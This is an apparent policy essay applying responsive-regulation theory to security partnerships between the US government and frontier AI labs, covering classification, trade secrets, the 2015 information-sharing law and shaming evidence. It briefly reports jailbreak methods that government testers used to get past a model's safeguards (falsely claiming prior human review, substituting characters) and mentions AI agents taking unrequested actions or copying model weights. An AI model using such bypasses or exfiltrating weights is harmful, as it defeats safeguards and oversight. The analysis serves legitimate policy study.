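# Secrecy and Classification as Limits on Co-Regulation of AI Lab Security

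## Responsive regulation and the security partnerships between governments and AI labs

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models. Foreign intelligence services have good reason to steal from these companies, and a company on its own will struggle to keep out a determined state. Governments have therefore begun to work with the labs, mostly through voluntary arrangements. Officials test models before release, give security advice and pass on warnings, and the labs give them access to models and share some of what they know.

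Regulators in older industries have also long relied on cooperation. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) sets out the best-known theory of when cooperation works. In this theory, a regulator starts with persuasion, turns to penalties if persuasion fails, and returns to cooperation once the firm reforms. Several of the regulator's tools depend on outsiders learning what the firm did wrong. In lab security, that information is often secret because the government has classified it or because publishing it would help future thieves.

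### What foreign states want from a lab

An AI lab's most valuable possession is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without the cost of training it, and can strip out the developer's safeguards. American officials took this more seriously in the spring of 2026, when, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026), the hacking abilities of Anthropic's new Mythos model alarmed them. A state that stole the weights of such a model would have a tool for breaking into other people's computers, and the developer could not switch it off.

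Model weights become outdated quickly, though. Knowing a lab's training methods (how it chooses its data, which techniques worked, which expensive experiments failed) lets a rival build the next model as well as copy the present one. Employees carry much of this knowledge in their heads, so a spy may do better by recruiting an engineer than by attacking a server. A distillation attack doesn't even require a break-in. The attacker sends a model enormous numbers of questions and trains a second model on the answers.

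A lab must also guard what it knows about its own weaknesses, such as unpatched servers, contractors with too much access, and prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. This complicates regulation, because attackers could use an inspector's report on a lab's security to get in until the lab fixes the weaknesses it lists. A factory inspector's report of a missing guard rail, by comparison, is of little use to anyone who wants to do harm.

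### Persuasion first

Ayres and Braithwaite were trying to settle a dispute between people who thought firms obey only under threat and people who thought persuasion was enough. Part of their answer drew on a game-theoretic model by the political scientist John Scholz, which treats regulator and firm as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both do better by cooperating than by fighting, but in any one round each can gain by exploiting the other's good faith. One strategy that does well in this game is tit-for-tat, in which the regulator cooperates until the firm cheats, then punishes it only until it complies again.

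In Scholz's model, firms care only about money, but Braithwaite found managers with more mixed motives in his fieldwork in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. Quite often they did costly things because the law required it, or because an inspector had convinced them that residents would benefit, even when refusing carried almost no legal risk. Treating these managers as crooks insulted them and eroded their good will, while relying on persuasion alone let firms that did care only about money take advantage of the regulator. Two very different accounts of business motives therefore led to the same policy, which is the main reason given for considering it robust.

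They also had practical reasons for trying persuasion before punishment. Punishment is expensive, and a mining inspectorate that prosecutes first will spend more time in court than in mines. Friendly inspectors also learn more about hazards. Braithwaite watched safety directors take an inspector aside, point to a hazard that head office would not pay to fix, and ask the inspector to insist that it be fixed. This matters a good deal for AI lab security, because a lab's engineers probably know where its defences are weak.

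Responsive regulation works only if a threat backs the persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, based on his time at the US Office of Price Administration in the Second World War, that about 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would probably comply, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5 percent was credible. This is an administrator's impression, not a measurement. If it is roughly right, the 75 percent must somehow learn that the 5 percent were punished.

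Responsive regulation's claim that gentle persuasion and strong powers go together draws on a study of 96 Australian agencies. The study found a group of "benign big guns", agencies that could close a business or halt an oil rig but almost never did. This shows that such agencies exist, but it is weaker evidence that they secure better compliance than other agencies do.

Lab security also poses a problem for the theory that nursing homes do not. A regulator playing tit-for-tat can tolerate being cheated once because it can respond in the next round. But a lab that skimps on security once may have its model weights stolen, and no later penalty or reform can recover them. Most lapses will not end in theft, so the regulator can usually still respond, but the case for starting gently is weaker where a single failure can be permanent.

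### A factory climbs the enforcement pyramid

The enforcement pyramid arranges a regulator's possible responses in order, with the widest level at the base because most regulatory work happens there. Ayres and Braithwaite's example has six levels: persuasion, a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, licence suspension and licence revocation.

Suppose solvent vapour collects in the mixing room of a paint factory. An inspector explains the danger to the manager and recommends a better fan. Nobody else needs to know, and the conversation probably goes better in private. Three months later the fan still hasn't been installed, so the agency sends a warning letter. The letter can also be private, because it works by threatening further action. When the letter fails, the agency imposes a civil penalty, which is a fine without a criminal conviction. The factory loses the money even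 if the fine is secret, but its reputation doesn't suffer and other factories don't learn from the penalty.

Criminal prosecution is hard to carry out without an audience. Prosecutors have to prove the case to a court, the company can contest the evidence, and much of a conviction's force comes from public condemnation. The next step up is to shut the plant temporarily, and the last is to revoke its licence permanently. A closure stops the plant whether or not anyone is watching, but it also puts people out of work, so the agency will have to justify it to politicians and the press, which means showing them the vapour readings. Ayres and Braithwaite stress that a regulator can only use sanctions that the community finds proportionate to the offence, and the community cannot judge that if it cannot see the offence.

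If the manager installs the fan at any point on the way up, the agency comes back down.

Intermediate sanctions matter because an agency whose only power is to take a television station off the air can use it only against the most extraordinary offences, and the station's owners know it. Scott, in *The regulatory state and beyond*, calls a structure with a large gap above the warnings a "broken pyramid", and thinks it arguably worse than having no formal sanctions. Scott also describes British bodies that had no formal sanctions, among them the prisons inspectorate and the National Audit Office. They advised, sometimes warned, and, as their strongest measure, used the media to name the offender.

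Lawyers have objected that responsive regulation treats similar breaches differently depending on how the firm behaves, and leaves officials wide discretion that outsiders cannot follow. Scott replies that regulators should publish their enforcement policies and what they do under them. Britain partly did this in its Enforcement Concordat of 1998, in which agencies agreed to be open about how they enforce. Publication is a good answer for factories, but it is harder where the enforcement record is itself sensitive.

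Braithwaite later added a pyramid of supports, including praise, practical help and recognition, to the pyramid of sanctions. A nursing home administrator in the 1992 book had complained that inspectors never wrote down anything the home did right, although every child psychologist recommends praise. The principle behind the supports is that a regulator should identify and expand strengths as well as find and fix problems. Industry leaders raise standards, and the regulator uses their example to bring the laggards up. An official can praise and help a lab's security team in private, but public recognition and holding up the best lab as a model for the others both need an audience, as shaming does.

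### Between self-regulation and command

Under co-regulation, firms write or run much of the regime, and the state oversees it and can step in. Under self-regulation, firms write and police the rules, and the state stays out. Under command by rule, the state writes detailed requirements and punishes breaches. Ayres and Braithwaite placed "enforced self-regulation" between these last two. Each firm writes its own rules, the state publicly ratifies them, and the state enforces them if the firm does not.

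Ayres and Braithwaite thought heavy reliance on persuasion was unavoidable in industries where technology changes too fast for detailed regulations to keep up, and AI development fits that description well. Government rules for protecting model weights might be out of date before officials finished consulting on them. Knowledge is also divided between the lab's engineers, who understand their own systems, and the government, which knows more about the spies.

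A regulator on friendly terms with an industry may begin to serve it. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed tripartism, which gives public interest groups a formal part in regulation, to guard against this kind of capture.

### What each side brings to a security partnership

The state can offer a lab what Braithwaite calls supports. One is threat intelligence, such as which foreign service is targeting the lab, through which supplier and with what tools. No company can gather this by itself. Another is direct help with security. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, to build partnerships with willing companies. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government*, a guide from an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices, lists what these partnerships could involve: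 joint exercises in which a friendly team attacks the lab's systems, help with vetting staff, stronger data-centre security, research too demanding for the private sector alone, and defence against distillation attacks.

The lab gives the government access to its models and its staff's expertise, and tells it what has gone wrong. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, distinguishes two ways of passing on news of incidents. Information sharing is a continuing exchange in several directions, intended for learning, while incident reporting is formal notice to a designated government body. A lab may share information much more freely than it files formal reports, because a formal report can lead to enforcement action.

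In the United States, even formal reporting is so far largely voluntary. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, the last two of which are to notify government and to share information publicly. The guidance covers "control incidents", in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take, and it advises labs to watch for channels through which an agent could copy model weights. Theft of the weights by a foreign spy would fall outside this definition and count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

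### The CAISI agreements

The clearest working example is a set of testing agreements between the leading labs and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The office began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. On 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones. By October it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but the agreements are still best known under the old name.

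NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how the agreements work. Government evaluators test a model before its public release and may assess it again afterwards. Developers often provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators can see the model's full capabilities. Staff from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

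At least once, this produced the result that responsive regulation would predict at the base of the pyramid. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) recounts that the centre's work with Anthropic exposed ways past the model's safeguards, such as claiming that human review had already taken place or substituting characters in a request. The government told Anthropic about these weaknesses, and the company fixed them without being penalised.

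However, these are tests of models. In March, NIST (2026) listed protecting American AI from adversaries among CAISI's focus areas, but the May announcement describes no inspection of a lab's networks, buildings or staff. The NSA has most of the expertise for such inspections, and other bodies handle other parts of the work. The table is based on Horizon's June 2026 map and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's current page.

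| Body | Part in AI security |
|---|---|
| CAISI (Commerce Department) | Main contact for industry; holds the voluntary agreements; leads unclassified evaluations |
| NSA (Department of War) | Security partnerships with willing labs; decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under Executive Order 14409 |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (Homeland Security) | Runs cyber defence for most civilian federal agencies; advises operators of critical infrastructure |
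| Treasury | Leads a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws; helps lead work on a classified test of models' hacking ability |
| FBI | Investigates computer intrusions |
| Director of National Intelligence | Sets priorities for intelligence on foreign AI |
| Energy Department laboratories | Classified facilities and weapons expertise; possible hosts for classified evaluations |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (Commerce Department) | Administers export controls |
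| Office of the National Cyber Director (White House) | Reportedly led much of the drafting of the executive order; consulted on most of the work under it |

The roles of the government bodies involved keep changing. CISA had lost about a third of its staff in the year to June, and in November *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) found it missing from public discussion of the new group. The White House has also taken a more direct role in the work. In September, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that it wanted American officials to see new OpenAI and Anthropic models before CAISI's British counterpart did. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, cites two former officials who said that CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre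 had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

As co-regulation, these partnerships are weakest in the state's ability to step in. The labs joined voluntarily, and NIST's announcement mentions no penalty for a lab that withholds a model or ignores a finding. The government does have heavy sanctions elsewhere. Horizon notes that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, though according to SecureWorld the reason was the company's refusal to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, not poor security. The government has very little between friendly advice and sanctions this severe, which closely resembles Scott's broken pyramid. The British inspectorates filled the same gap with publicity, but ABC News reported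 that CAISI has stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress began asking why in August.

Suppose the NSA intercepts a message showing that a foreign service has found a way into a lab's servers through a flaw the lab had promised to repair. An official can privately ask a suitably cleared employee for the repair, and if the lab makes it, persuasion has worked. If the lab delays, the government must show the message to a court, the other labs, Congress or the public to move much higher up the enforcement pyramid. Showing it may reveal to the foreign service that the NSA is intercepting its communications.

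## What is kept secret, by whom and for how long

The intercepted message and the unrepaired flaw in that example are both secret, but the NSA may need to hide the message for decades, while the lab needs to hide the flaw only until its engineers fix it. Four kinds of secrecy come up in cases like this: classified information, trade secrets, embargoes on unpatched vulnerabilities, and unclassified information that a statute shields from publication. A regulator who wants to publish a finding has to know which kind applies, because that determines who can give permission.

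### Classified information

Classified information is information that the government has formally marked as damaging to national security if disclosed, and that only authorised people may see. Presidents have written most of the rules. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials with the right authority classify information if they reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security. The government must also own, have produced or control the information.

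That second condition matters a good deal for AI labs. An NSA report about a theft meets it, but a lab's own server logs normally don't. A lab that found a theft in its logs could therefore announce it, even if the NSA had classified its own report on the same theft as Top Secret. (Nuclear weapons design is different, because Congress protected it separately by statute.)

The classifying official sets a date or event that will end the secrecy. If neither is obvious, the period is ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive material, though the official or a superior can lift the classification sooner. Under the White House's *Automatic Declassification* (2010), a section of the same order, records of permanent historical value lose their classification after 25 years whether or not anyone has reviewed them. Agencies can claim exemptions, such as for the names of human sources. AI models become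 outdated so quickly that, for AI labs, 25 years of secrecy is effectively permanent.

People who leak classified information can lose their clearances and their jobs. Prosecutors can also charge them under the Espionage Act of 1917, which carries up to ten years in prison for each offence. Oona Hathaway's *Secrecy's End* points out that the Act is almost two decades older than the classification system and prohibits disclosing "information relating to the national defense" rather than classified information. Courts have nonetheless accepted a classification marking as sufficient proof that disclosure could do harm. According to Hathaway, no court in an Espionage Act prosecution has examined whether a marking was correct. A lab employee who ignored a marking because it seemed unjustified would therefore be taking a serious risk.

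### Originator control and the tear-line

The agency that produced a secret keeps considerable control over it after sharing it. Under the 2009 order, an agency that receives a classified document may share it with other cleared people whose work requires it, unless the originating agency has marked the document as needing its permission. Intelligence agencies put this marking, known as ORCON (for "originator controlled"), on reports that could expose a source. The originating agency also handles outsiders' requests to declassify a record, under the White House's *Mandatory Declassification Review* (2010).

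As a result, the officials who most want to use a piece of evidence may not have the authority to release it. Suppose CAISI learns from an NSA report marked ORCON that a lab has ignored a serious flaw. CAISI can't quote the report in a letter to the lab's uncleared chief executive, or show it to a second lab with the same flaw, unless the NSA agrees. The NSA may well refuse in order to protect its source.

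The usual way round this is a tear-line. The author of an intelligence report writes the full version, draws a line under it, and adds a less sensitive version below for wider sharing. The full version might describe a conversation between two named foreign officers about how they got into a lab's servers, while the lower version might include only a warning that a foreign state is exploiting a particular flaw and advice to install the latest update. The recipient can pass on the lower version without asking for permission again.

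Congress built a similar arrangement into the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The text in PolicyRisk's *Sharing of Information by the Federal Government* (2026) requires agencies to have procedures for giving classified warnings to company representatives with clearances, and for giving other companies whatever the government can declassify. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the government's automated warning system can carry technical details from a classified operation if the details themselves are unclassified.

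A tear-line works well at the base of the enforcement pyramid, where an official only has to persuade a lab to fix something. It works less well if the lab disagrees, because the lab sees the government's conclusion without the evidence and cannot tell whether the warning is right. The official has nothing more to show it.

### Trade secrets and nondisclosure agreements

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors don't know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Model weights and training methods fit this description. The company imposes the secrecy itself, largely through nondisclosure agreements with staff and contractors, and can waive it at any time. The protection has no time limit and lasts until the secret gets out.

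An employee who breaks a nondisclosure agreement risks dismissal and a claim for damages. Stealing a trade secret is also a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. A federal employee who publishes a company's trade secrets without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year.

These agreements can hide poor security as well as good research. Federal law protects employees who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected violation of law. But most of the labs' commitments to the federal government are voluntary, so an engineer who knows that their lab has broken a security promise may have no legal violation to report.

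### Embargoes on unpatched flaws

A researcher who finds a software flaw normally tells the maker privately and agrees with the maker not to publish until a repair is ready. This agreed delay is called an embargo, and it is commonly limited to 90 days. After that, many researchers publish even if the repair isn't finished, because makers without a deadline tend to put repairs off. The embargo is therefore a small example of responsive regulation, since it starts with a private request and moves to publicity if the maker ignores it.

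A researcher who publishes a vulnerability early rarely breaks a law, but loses the trust of software makers and probably stops getting early notice of other people's discoveries. Congress has partly adopted the custom of waiting. The U.S. Code requires CISA's director to develop principles, in line with common industry practice, for when and how to share vulnerabilities that companies describe in their incident reports.

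Most embargoes end within months, but some flaws in AI models cannot be fully fixed. After a lab trains a model to refuse a prompt that defeats its safeguards, a slightly reworded version may still work, so the reason for keeping the flaw secret can remain after any deadline has passed.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Labs will tell the government less about their security if publicity or a penalty may follow. The 2015 Act addresses both concerns by limiting what officials may disclose and how they may use the information.

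The Act covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), an indicator is information necessary to describe or identify things like a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, or the harm from an incident, including what information the intruders took. A defensive measure is a technique or device that detects, prevents or reduces a threat. A lab's report that someone had copied its weights through a particular flaw would qualify as an indicator.

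Distillation attacks fit the definition of a threat less well, because it excludes anything that only breaks a consumer's terms of service. An attacker who merely asks a model millions of questions may be doing little more than that. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quotes Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence. He thought the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what is needed for AI, but that Congress should add distillation.

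The Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to request federal records. When a lab shares an indicator under the 2015 Act, the U.S. Code requires officials to withhold it from such requests "without discretion". State and local disclosure laws do not apply to it either, and the lab keeps its trade secret protection.

Inside government, officials may use the indicator only for listed purposes:

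- protecting information systems, and identifying threats and vulnerabilities
- responding to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm
- responding to serious threats to children
- preventing or prosecuting certain crimes, including espionage and trade secret theft

No federal, state, tribal or local government may use an indicator to regulate a firm's lawful activities or anything the firm does to comply with mandatory standards. The ban expressly includes enforcement actions. The main exception allows agencies with specific authority over cybersecurity to use indicators to inform the development or implementation of regulations. A prosecutor could therefore use a lab's report against the spies who stole its weights, and an agency could use it to write a better rule for every lab, but not to fine that lab for its lawful security choices.

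The word "lawful" leaves some doubt. A regulator might argue that a lab that broke a binding security rule acted unlawfully and so has no protection. But penalising bad security is not among the listed purposes, so the lab's lawyers would contest that argument.

Companies also get immunity from lawsuits over sharing indicators, and from antitrust law when they share with one another for cybersecurity. To get immunity from lawsuits when it submits an indicator to the government electronically, a company generally has to use a system at the Department of Homeland Security. The president may designate another agency to run a second system, but not the Defense Department or the NSA. This complicates the security partnerships described earlier, because a lab that emails a new indicator straight to its NSA partners may not get the immunity. The lab can discuss the indicator with them after submitting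 it through the proper system.

All of this sharing is voluntary. The Act does not authorize agencies to make their own warnings or a government contract conditional on a lab supplying indicators, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal law.

The safety directors who pointed out hazards to mine inspectors in Braithwaite's fieldwork were taking a risk. The 2015 Act removes much of that risk for a lab's engineers, but in exchange the government gives up evidence that responsive regulation would need higher up the enforcement pyramid. Making reports compulsory does not necessarily remove this trade-off. A 2022 law requires certain companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA, but CustomsMobile shows that Congress also exempted those reports from freedom-of-information requests and restricted their use in regulatory actions.

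### Whether the 2015 Act is still in force

The Act is still in force, but on a very short extension. Congress originally gave it ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025. A funding bill revived it on 12 November 2025 until the end of January 2026 (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*). A later spending law extended it to 30 September 2026. Another stopgap then extended its protections until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). As of 30 November 2026, Congress had not passed a successor to that stopgap (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).

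Banks and utilities want the protections to run until 2035, and a long renewal has support in both parties. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked it. He wants an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, which has little to do with sharing threat information.

If the Act lapses again, a saving clause in the U.S. Code will keep protecting information that labs have already shared, but new reports will not be protected. The Congressional Research Service warns that companies may then share less with the government and with each other. But Daniel told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change" in sharing over the past year, though the uncertainty may have put off organisations that were thinking of starting. A long lapse could do more damage, partly because the government has since built new programmes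 on the Act. In July, for example, the administration announced GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in a freedom-of-information lawsuit over the government's AI framework, quotes a senior official admitting that the effort is "fundamentally challenged" without renewal.

### Protected critical infrastructure information

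An older law, the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, has no expiry date. It covers a wider range of material than the 2015 Act, including past security tests, risk audits and repair plans. A lab would first have to show that its systems count as critical infrastructure or protected systems.

To get this protection, a company must submit the information voluntarily and mark it with a statement that it expects protection under the Act. The U.S. Code (2024) exempts the information and the company's identity from freedom-of-information requests. If the company submitted the information in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. Officials may still use it in criminal investigations and disclose it to Congress or to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. An official who knowingly releases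 it without authority faces up to a year in prison and must be removed from their job.

The 2002 Act could protect only part of a lab's security record. Statements a company makes during licensing or other regulatory proceedings do not count as voluntary. Officials who obtain the same facts another way, such as by their own inspection, can use them freely. A lab must still file any report it owes the government under another law. Officials may also warn other companies or the public about a threat, as long as they conceal which company told them. So a regulator with the power to inspect is in a much stronger position under this Act than a body like CAISI, which depends on what labs volunteer.

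### An intercepted theft

Suppose the lab in the earlier example puts off its repair too long. The NSA intercepts a second message, in which a foreign officer reports having copied the lab's weights. That report contains at least five facts, and each can stop being secret at a different time.

| Fact | What keeps it secret | Who can release it | When the secrecy could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theft happened | Classification, while the intercept is the only evidence | The NSA; the lab, if it finds its own evidence | Days or weeks, if the lab's logs show the theft |
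| Which lab | Classification at first; then the lab's business confidentiality, and the 2002 Act if the lab reports under it | The NSA at first; then the lab | When the lab decides to say so, or a law requires it to |
| Which flaw | Classification at first; then an embargo, and the 2015 Act for the lab's own report | The NSA at first; then the lab or the software's maker | When everyone with the same flaw has repaired it |
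| Who did it | Classification | The NSA, probably with White House approval | When the government decides to accuse the foreign state, or never |
| How the NSA knows | Classification, with originator control | The NSA | Decades, possibly longer than 25 years |

Whether a theft can be disclosed depends most on whether the lab has its own evidence. The NSA can send the lab a tear-line that names a server and a date but leaves out the intercept. If the lab's engineers then find traces of the intruder, the evidence of the theft is no longer all classified. The lab can tell its investors, its customers or another lab with the same flaw, and a regulator can ask to see the logs.

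The NSA may object even to the lab announcing the theft. The foreign intelligence service already knows that it stole the weights, so it would learn from an announcement only that someone in America has found out. But if the lab had missed the intrusion for three months and then announced it a day after the officer's message, the service might guess that someone had tipped off the lab. The NSA could ask the lab to wait until a routine audit provides a believable explanation for the discovery. During the delay, the other labs remain exposed unless the NSA also sends them a tear-line about the flaw.

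Some facts may be impossible to share without revealing who was involved. Describing a flaw in software that only one lab uses identifies the lab, and describing a technique that only one foreign service uses identifies that service as the thief.

### Is the secrecy necessary?

People who have run the classification system think it keeps far too much secret. William Leonard, a former head of the office that oversees it, told Congress that over half of classified information "really should not be classified", even where it met the criteria. In 2016, a committee chairman said estimates ranged from 50 to 90 percent. Hathaway, who collects these remarks, also cites Michael Hayden, a former director of both the CIA and the NSA, who complained about receiving a "Merry Christmas" email marked Top Secret. These are impressions from well-placed people rather than measured error rates, but nearly all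 of them suggest that too much is classified.

Steven Aftergood (2013), in *An Inquiry into the Dynamics of Government Secrecy*, puts much of the blame on the test for classification. The 2009 order defines damage to national security simply as harm to national defence or foreign relations. Officials must be able to describe the harm they expect, but they do not have to write it down. President Nixon's 1972 order at least gave examples for Top Secret material, such as a disclosure that could lead to armed hostilities. With so little guidance, officials reach different answers about the same fact. In a 2004 Senate report on Iraq, an official deleted the price that Iraqi agents had agreed to pay for aluminium tubes, but the report gives it nine pages later as $17.50 each.

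Hathaway argues that overclassification harms security as well as democracy, because officials who must guard everything pay less attention to the secrets that matter, and agencies find it harder to work together. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 similarly found, in a passage Aftergood quotes, that officials risked punishment for sharing information and had few rewards for doing so. The same problem could easily arise in lab security. If an NSA analyst learns how spies got into one lab and the report never leaves the agency, spies could use the same method on another lab.

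Intelligence agencies reply that a fact can look harmless and still reveal how they learned it. A foreign service that reads about its own theft in the press can work out which of its officers knew of it and which channels carried word of it. If it then changes its codes, the NSA loses that intercept and every later warning it might have provided, including warnings to other labs. Critics of overclassification largely accept this. Aftergood treats confidential sources, continuing military operations and the designs of advanced military technology as clear cases for secrecy, and Hathaway expects government secrecy would persist even without a formal classification system.

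But officials have also used this kind of argument when it was much weaker. In 1999 George Tenet, then director of central intelligence, swore that publishing the intelligence budget would damage national security, even though the government had published the total in each of the two previous years. He reasoned that a requested increase or decrease would show foreign governments how the United States rated its own intelligence programmes. Aftergood had sued for the figures, and the court sided with Tenet. The government began publishing the total again in 2007, and later also published its budget requests, which Tenet had said would reveal the most.

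In the case of the stolen weights, the agencies have a very strong argument for keeping secret how the NSA knows, for as long as the intercept is useful. Their argument for keeping the theft itself, the lab's name and the flaw secret is strong only while a foreign service would have no explanation for an announcement other than the intercept. Once the lab has its own evidence and the other labs have made their repairs, keeping those facts secret protects little. But the NSA makes that judgment about its own report. It would lose the intercept if an announcement exposed it, and would gain very little from letting a regulator name the lab.

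## Naming and shaming, and why it needs publicity

A regulator that names a failing firm leaves the punishment to other people. Customers may go elsewhere, investors may sell their shares, and voters may ask why nobody acted sooner. Naming and shaming therefore takes few resources, and it is attractive to a body like CAISI that cannot fine anyone. But the regulator must be free to tell those people what happened.

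### How shaming is supposed to work

The argument for shaming depends on five conditions:

1. An audience learns of the failure.
2. The audience can attribute it to a particular firm, and to something that firm did badly.
3. The audience cares.
4. The audience can respond in a way that costs the firm something.
5. Firms foresee that response and invest in security to avoid it.

Suppose a lab forgets to close a former contractor's account, and a thief uses it to copy the lab's weights. A regulator publishes what happened. A bank that was about to buy the lab's services reads the report and chooses a competitor, and security teams at other labs check their own contractors' accounts that same afternoon. Those checks are the most valuable result, because the first lab can't undo the theft.

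Shaming very few firms can therefore do a lot of good, as long as executives expect publicity when they fail. The audience also has to know whether the firm was at fault. A lab that has lost its weights to a foreign intelligence service can say it was the victim of an unstoppable attacker, and sometimes it will be right. Customers can only judge that claim if somebody tells them how the thieves got in and whether a competent lab would have kept them out.

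Each kind of secrecy described earlier interferes with this process at a different point.

| Kind of secrecy | Effect on shaming |
|---|---|
| Classified information | If intelligence is the only evidence, the audience never learns of the failure. If officials release only their conclusion, the audience cannot judge whether the lab was at fault. |
| Trade secrets and nondisclosure agreements | The audience usually learns of the failure only if the lab chooses to announce it. The lab can still hide what the thieves took, so outsiders don't know how much to care. |
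| Embargoes on unpatched flaws | The audience learns late, when it may care less and has missed the chance to protect itself. |
| Protected unclassified information | The audience may learn that some firm failed, but not which one. |

Secrecy can also distort what firms spend money on. A lab's executives know that customers will notice an outage and that a leak of customer data will probably reach the press. But they may reasonably expect that the public will never hear about a theft of weights that only the NSA has detected. If they worry mainly about reputation, they will spend first on preventing outages and data leaks, even though a theft of weights could do far more harm.

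### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The best evidence that publicity deters violations comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that inspects workplaces, began issuing press releases about facilities that had broken its rules. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) studied what happened at other workplaces afterwards.

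Johnson used OSHA's cutoff for press releases to estimate the effect of publicity. Simply comparing publicised and unpublicised firms would have been misleading, because OSHA publicised the worst offenders, and these probably differed from other firms in many ways. Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* explains that the policy required a press release for any fine of at least $40,000, and that OSHA sent the releases to local media and trade publications. A factory fined $39,000 is probably about as dangerous as one fined $41,000, but only the second gets a press release. If workplaces near the second factory then improve more than workplaces near the first, the publicity is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Johnson's sample covered 150,000 inspections, according to *What are the impacts of disclosing workplace safety violations by companies?*, a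 summary by the Brazilian institute IDP.

Johnson found that publicising one facility's violations led other facilities to comply substantially better and have fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. *Study*, an article in the building trade journal JLC, reports that nearby facilities improved more than if OSHA had inspected each of them directly.

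In a draft of the paper, Johnson (2017) separated the effect of shaming on the publicised firm ("specific deterrence") from its effect on firms that want to avoid the same treatment ("general deterrence"). The improvement at neighbouring workplaces is general deterrence, the kind that matters most for stolen weights.

The evidence also suggests that employers responded because they feared costly reactions from their own workers, who might, for example, demand better conditions or leave after reading about a dangerous plant nearby. This depends on workers hearing the news and having some power to act on it. The American Economic Association warns in an article about the study that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers may reduce the effect.

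This is unusually strong evidence for a claim about deterrence, because firms just above and just below the $40,000 cutoff were otherwise similar. But it comes from one agency and concerns physical hazards.

### Would it work for lab security?

A worker can see an unguarded machine, and everyone in the plant knows when somebody gets hurt. But when someone copies a lab's model weights, the originals stay in place and the lab's products run as before, so even the lab may not notice. The public therefore depends almost completely on whoever discovers the theft to announce it.

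The workers in Johnson's study were also the people at risk, which gave them a strong reason to respond. A company that uses a lab's model to answer customer emails loses nothing when a foreign state copies the weights. The harm falls on the people the state later attacks with the stolen model, who may never have dealt with the lab and so have no contract to cancel. Investors have a better reason to care, because they paid for technology that a rival may now have for free. The lab's engineers may care too, and they can easily find work elsewhere. If shaming works on AI labs, it will probably work through investors, staff and government customers more than through the public.

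The comparison with 210 inspections is a poor guide to labs, though. OSHA has far more workplaces to cover than it can visit, so a press release that frightens employers across a district saves it a lot of work. CAISI has agreements with five companies, and a regulator with five labs to watch could inspect all of them every year.

Publicity could also discourage labs from being candid with the regulator, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act tries to protect that kind of candour. An OSHA inspector can find an unguarded machine without much help from the owner, but a lab's regulator will usually need the lab's engineers to explain their logs. The US electricity industry has faced a version of this problem for years.

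### The dispute over naming electric utilities

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the reliability of the US transmission grid. Under its supervision, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-governmental body, develops and enforces mandatory standards, including cybersecurity standards. When NERC penalises a utility, it files a notice of penalty with FERC. The penalty takes effect on the 31st day after filing unless the utility requests a review or FERC decides to hold one. This form of co-regulation includes fines, while the CAISI agreements do not.

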